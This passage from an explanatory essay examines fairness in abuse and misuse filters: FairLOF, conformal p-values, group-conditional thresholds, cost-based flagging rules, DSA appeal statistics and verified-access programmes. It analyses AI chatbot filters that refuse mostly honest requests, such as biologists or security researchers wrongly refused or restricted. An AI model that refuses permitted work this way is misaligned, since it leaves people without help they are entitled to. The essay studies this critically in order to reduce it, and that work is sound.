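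Other methods use the group label when they score a case. P and Abraham built FairLOF by modifying local outlier factor, which compares each person with their nearest neighbours. FairLOF shortens the distances for people whose neighbours mostly belong to other groups. On four datasets, the mix of groups among flagged people moved about 30% closer to the mix in the data, by one of their two measures. FairLOF replaced up to about 12% of the flagged people, but the replacements had almost the same outlier scores, and the total score of everyone flagged usually fell by less than 1%. P and Abraham had no record of who the true outliers were, so the effect on detecting them is unknown.

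FairLOF would do little for a rare legitimate group, because it multiplies its correction to distances by the group's share of the data. P and Abraham added this factor to avoid overcorrecting for small groups, whose members' neighbours nearly all belong to other groups. For a group that makes up 0.5% of the data, this factor limits the change in distance to less than 1%.

Quotas, such as flagging the highest-scoring 1% of each group, look simpler, but P and Abraham point out that they fail when groups intersect. With 200 nationalities and ten ethnicities, there are 2,000 combinations. If reviewers can examine only a few hundred cases, they will review nobody from most combinations, however suspicious the members look.

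A more flexible approach is to ask how unusual a score is among honest people of the same kind. The conformal p-value answers this with a simple count:

p = (1 + number of honest people who score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of honest people in a comparison set that the detector did not train on, and a high score is suspicious. If the site flags everyone with a p-value of 1% or less, it will flag at most 1% of honest newcomers on average, provided they resemble the comparison set. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the method as a wrapper that works with any detector's score, so nobody has to retrain the detector.

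If a filter compares everyone with the same set of honest people, its 1% limit on false positives holds only on average, and the rate in a small group can still be 20%. A group-conditional p-value compares a person with a one-word name only with honest people who also have one-word names, so the 1% limit holds within that group too.

Giving a minority group a separate, higher threshold flags fewer of its honest members but misses more abuse. In the earlier example of noisy records, a threshold that flagged 2% of honest people in the majority flagged 8.5% in a minority whose scores had a 50% larger standard deviation. Suppose the minority's fakes have the same spread as its honest members but score three majority standard deviations higher on average. The common threshold catches 74% of these fakes. A separate threshold that cuts the minority's false positive rate to 2% catches only 48%.

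Small groups also make the limit unreliable. With 30 honest people to compare against, the lowest possible p-value is 1/31, or 3.2%, so a site with a 1% limit would never flag anyone in the group. With 99 people, the false positive rate averages 1%, but about one comparison set in 20 would give a rate of 3% or more. With 999 people, about one set in 20 would give a rate of 1.6% or more. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, developed a stricter version whose guarantee holds for the particular comparison set an operator has, not just on average across possible sets.

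Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 groups, too many to fill a comparison set for each. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (Zhou and Sesia, 2024) describes software that looks for the trait that matters most instead. The software tests each person in the comparison set as if they were a newcomer, then finds the group with the highest rate of wrong flags for each trait. If the highest of these rates is clearly above the limit, the software compares each newcomer only with people who match them on that trait. Engineers still have to list the traits in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover every group.

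*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) instead pulls each small group's threshold towards the overall one. This makes the threshold steadier, but the smallest groups end up with nearly the same threshold as everyone else, which was the original problem.

Even a sound guarantee that a filter is equally reliable for every group may not produce equal results once human reviewers use its output. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) cites randomised trials of software that gives people a list of likely answers to help them decide. Making the lists equally reliable for every group led to unequal results in the decisions people made with them.

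The text of a message sometimes shows which group it belongs to. A misuse filter can detect that a message is in dialect, or that it contains a puzzle, without any information about the writer. A company could compare such a message with harmless messages of the same kind, and 999 harmless messages are easier to find than 999 people with one-word names. The harmless messages should come from many writers, because a thousand messages from ten people would mostly reflect how those ten write.

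### Judging what people do

An operator can also stop using the rare trait. This works best if the filter looks instead for the abuse itself, or for something abusers can't do without. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes limits the company uses against bots, which restrict how fast an account can post or perform other actions. Such a limit applies equally to Dana Lone Hill and Sarah Miller.

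Some rules are much easier to automate than others. In the first half of 2025, software made 99% of Facebook's spam removals in the EU, but only 15% of those for bullying and 11% of those for violence and incitement. Software can catch some spam by counting posts or recognising a copied link, but it has to understand the text to tell a threat from a joke. AI misuse filters mostly enforce the harder kind of rule, because a single polite question can be dangerous, and limiting how fast people send messages wouldn't catch it.

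Filters can rely less on wording if they score the answer as well as the question and check whether the text would help somebody do harm. The model writes the answer, so the user's dialect or odd punctuation should affect it less than they affect the question. Anthropic's filter already scores the whole exchange.

Behaviour isn't always a better clue to misuse than identity. For example, a filter that flags people for using ChatGPT at unusual hours could flag a night-shift nurse who has done nothing wrong.

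Judging accounts by their behaviour takes time, which is why LinkedIn scored names at sign-up. A site that doesn't score names could limit every new account to, say, 20 messages a day in its first week. Honest newcomers would rarely notice, and a spammer would need far more accounts to send the same number of messages.

### How sure should a filter be?

Let p be the probability that a case is abusive, C_fp the cost of a false positive and C_fn the cost of a miss. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, because the flag does harm only if the person is honest. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

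p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

| Harm of a wrong flag compared with a miss | Flag when the chance of abuse exceeds |
|---|---|
| Ten times as bad | 91% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| A tenth as bad | 9% |
| A thousandth as bad | 0.1% |

Locking someone out for a week over a suspected spam message should probably require much stronger evidence than showing them a CAPTCHA, so the same classifier score can justify a CAPTCHA but not a lockout.

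The rule depends on the probabilities being right for the person concerned. The classifier gave every account with a one-word name a 34% chance of being fake. That estimate would exceed a 9% threshold even for Indonesian users, whose real chance was 1.3%. The rule also counts every refusal as equally harmful, though 20 refusals in a month probably harm one biologist more than a single refusal harms each of 20 people.

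If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is about 0.1%, and most of the people refused by a filter that follows the rule will be innocent. Suppose an AI system receives a million requests. The filter gives 1,000 of them a 5% chance of misuse and another 10,000 a 0.2% chance, and the rest are harmless. If these probabilities are correct, the two groups contain 50 and 20 cases of misuse. Both groups are above the threshold, so the filter refuses all 11,000 requests, of which 10,930 (99.4%) are honest.

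The company could raise the threshold or make each flag less harmful. Suppose it has a cheap check that does a tenth as much harm as a refusal but lets 10% of misuse through. Counting a wrong refusal as 1 and a miss as 1,000, the options compare like this:

| Response | Harm to honest users | Harm from missed misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all 11,000 | 10,930 | 0 | 10,930 |
| Refuse only the riskiest 1,000 | 950 | 20,000 | 20,950 |
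| Check all 11,000 | 1,093 | 7,000 | 8,093 |
| Refuse the riskiest 1,000 and check the other 10,000 | 1,948 | 2,000 | 3,948 |

Raising the threshold nearly doubles the total harm, while using the check for weak flags cuts it by almost two-thirds. The check on the 10,000 would still result in less harm than refusal if it let through eight of the 20 cases of misuse.

The result changes if a miss is a million times as bad as a wrong refusal, as it might be for a biological weapon. Two missed cases would then outweigh all the wrong refusals together. For such requests, the milder step must let almost no misuse through. It could be a second, more careful classifier, like the one that clears about 99% of the exchanges Anthropic's probe sends it. That check requires nothing of users. A company could also answer the harmless part of a question, or hold the answer until a specialist has read it.

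Asking users why they want to know is a weaker check, because anyone can type "I'm a nurse".

Companies can also keep a weak flag from counting towards a ban. In the earlier example, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of security engineers' requests restricted 58% of the engineers within a month, because three flags triggered a restriction. If a second check cleared nine out of ten wrong flags before they counted, fewer than 0.4% of the engineers would get three flags. This would reduce detection only slightly if the company still refused each suspicious request.

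### Reviewers and reports

A second look helps only if the reviewer has relevant knowledge that the filter lacks. Facebook's reviewers could mistake a Lakota surname for a joke, and a reviewer without training in biology might similarly reject a routine laboratory question. Meta's report mentions a tool that highlights slurs by region, along with notes explaining what certain words mean. These could help reviewers recognise a reclaimed slur if the notes cover friendly uses, but highlighting alone might make reviewers more suspicious of the word.

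Reports from users are often poor evidence. In the first half of 2025, users sent Facebook about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content in the EU, and 19% of them led to a removal or restriction. By comparison, between 43% and 79% of notices from organisations that EU countries had certified as "trusted flaggers" led to a removal. The range is wide because Meta couldn't tell whether 339 unsuccessful notices concerned Facebook or Instagram. Not every unsuccessful notice was wrong, but the difference suggests that platforms should give more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports were right.

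Platforms rarely punish false reports. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures that very large platforms published for the second half of 2025. The platforms suspended 1.65 million users for filing clearly unfounded complaints, nearly all of them on YouTube, but only 438 for sending clearly unfounded notices about other people. Someone who appeals too often thus seems far more likely to be penalized than someone who reports too often. Limiting reports would have helped the drag performers on Facebook, but it would matter less for chatbots, because strangers can't normally see a private conversation to report it.

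### What appeals achieve

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives users the right to complain to the platform and then to take the dispute to an independent body. Platforms don't have to follow that body's decision, but they must engage with it in good faith.

Platforms reverse many of their moderation decisions on appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports reversals in 30% of 165 million appeals since the law took effect. The rate varies widely by platform. In Maynard's figures, TikTok reversed 46% and YouTube under 10%. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* shows that its site Tumblr approved 42% of users' appeals in the second half of 2025.

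Independent bodies side with users even more often. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, 88% of them against the platform. That figure is misleading because in most of these cases the user won by default, as the platform had not supplied the content.

| Who decided, and when | Decisions | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
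| Platforms themselves, second half of 2025 (Maynard) | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Independent bodies, first half of 2025 (European Commission) | Over 1,800 disputes reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
| Independent bodies, second half of 2025 (Maynard) | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | 10,285 | 88% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions it could review | Under 150 | 35% |

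People choose which decisions to appeal, so none of these figures is a false discovery rate. The 35% figure is the most relevant to wrongly locked accounts, but it is based on very few cases. More than 5,000 disputes about suspensions were eligible. According to MyJoyOnline, Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 such cases.

The pattern was similar in the centre's first months. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) counted more than 1,500 decisions by August 2025, over three-quarters of them against the platform. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that about two-thirds of those were default decisions.

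Users who win a dispute don't always get anything restored. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from another dispute body, User Rights, where some of them work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84% of concluded cases, or 72% of those it could review in substance. Close to 90% of cases at TikTok ended as User Rights recommended, but only about 13% did at Meta's platforms.

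These bodies also exclude some people this kind of error affects. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about impersonation, which Meta accused the lawyer Mark S. Zuckerberg of.

Appeals also reveal content that platforms wrongly leave up. When Appeals Centre Europe could see the content, it disagreed with 52% of removals and with 63% of decisions to leave reported content up. For hate speech, the figures were 45% and 70%. If a platform only raised its threshold for removal, it would remove fewer innocent posts but leave up more hateful ones.

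Users can argue their case better if they know the reason for a decision. The first banned-account case taken by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, involved an Instagram user with 70,000 followers who had threatened a journalist. In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the board agreed with the ban but had concerns about due process. It also criticised Meta for running two systems for disabling accounts without enough transparency or consistency. According to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, the board proposed letting users submit written explanations and giving them a dashboard that shows their violations and the part AI played. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* notes that these were suggestions, not formal recommendations.

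AI companies could adopt most of this. Anthropic reversed its decision in 11% of appeals in the first half of 2026, well below the 30% to 39% on the large platforms. Its bans may be more accurate, or its reviewers may be harder to persuade. An independent body could help settle which, but Appeals Centre Europe covers six social networks and no chatbot. The company would also have to give such a body the conversation when the user agrees, because a default ruling made without it would not show whether the ban was right.

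### Letting specialists through

A verified-access programme, such as OpenAI's for security researchers, can reduce false positives on specialists without weakening the filter for unverified users. But if the programme checks names and faces, it can wrongly reject people with unusual names or gender presentations when they apply.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 honest security researchers, 50 have documents that don't match or faces that the software reads badly. The filter initially restricts 20% of these 50 and 20% of the other 950. A new programme then exempts anyone who passes an identity check, but only half of the 50 pass, compared with 95% of the 950.

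| | Other researchers restricted | The 50 restricted |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 20% | 20% |
| Programme, same filter for everyone else | 1% | 10% |
| Programme, stricter filter for everyone else | 2.5% | 25% |

In the second row everyone is better off, although the 50 unverified researchers are ten times as likely as their colleagues to face restrictions. In the third row, the company assumes that real researchers can always verify themselves, so it tightens the filter until it restricts half of those who haven't, leaving them worse off than before the programme existed. A company can avoid this if it judges the public filter by its errors on unverified specialists.

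A company can also accept other kinds of proof. A university or employer could vouch for its staff, though this would not help an amateur. Someone who wants to test a website could place a file on it to show that they control it. This is better evidence than a passport because the company needs to know whether the tester has permission, not the tester's name. Once a person has passed a check, they shouldn't have to repeat it because their name or face has changed.

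Even valid proof of identity doesn't establish what someone intends, and a verified researcher can sell an account or lose control of it. A company may therefore reasonably keep its weapons filter on for everyone.

### Will abusers imitate whoever gets an exemption?

Any rule that treats one group more leniently gives abusers a reason to imitate that group. Suppose a site stops flagging one-word names when 1,000 honest members and 20 fake accounts have them. If another 480 fake accounts then adopt one-word names, a third of the accounts with such names will be fake, and the site will have good reason to be suspicious of them again.

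Exempting one-word names, though, gives fakers very little, because they could already pass the filter with a name like Sarah Miller. They also still face the limits on messages and friend requests. The objection would be much stronger if a one-word name exempted an account from every check.

Separate thresholds are more vulnerable to undetected fakes. If a site's comparison set for a group has about 1,000 supposedly honest people, 20 fakes with high scores could fill the top 1%, and the detector would then flag hardly anyone in the group. The site can guard against this by investigating a random sample of the group's accounts from time to time and removing the fakes it finds. If the share of fakes rises, it can tighten the threshold again.

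The objection is strongest for AI misuse, because there the exemption itself is valuable. Someone who wants help breaking into a company gains a lot by passing as a security researcher, and anyone can claim to be one. A filter therefore shouldn't become much more permissive in response to a claim it can't check. This is the best argument for verified access, despite its problems with names and faces.

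It matters less for people whose wording the filter misclassifies. A company that trains its filter on more African American English, reclaimed slurs or puzzles doesn't have to raise the threshold for anyone, because the training makes the filter better at telling harmless messages from harmful ones. A filter trained on a dialect can still block a request for a nerve agent recipe written in that dialect.
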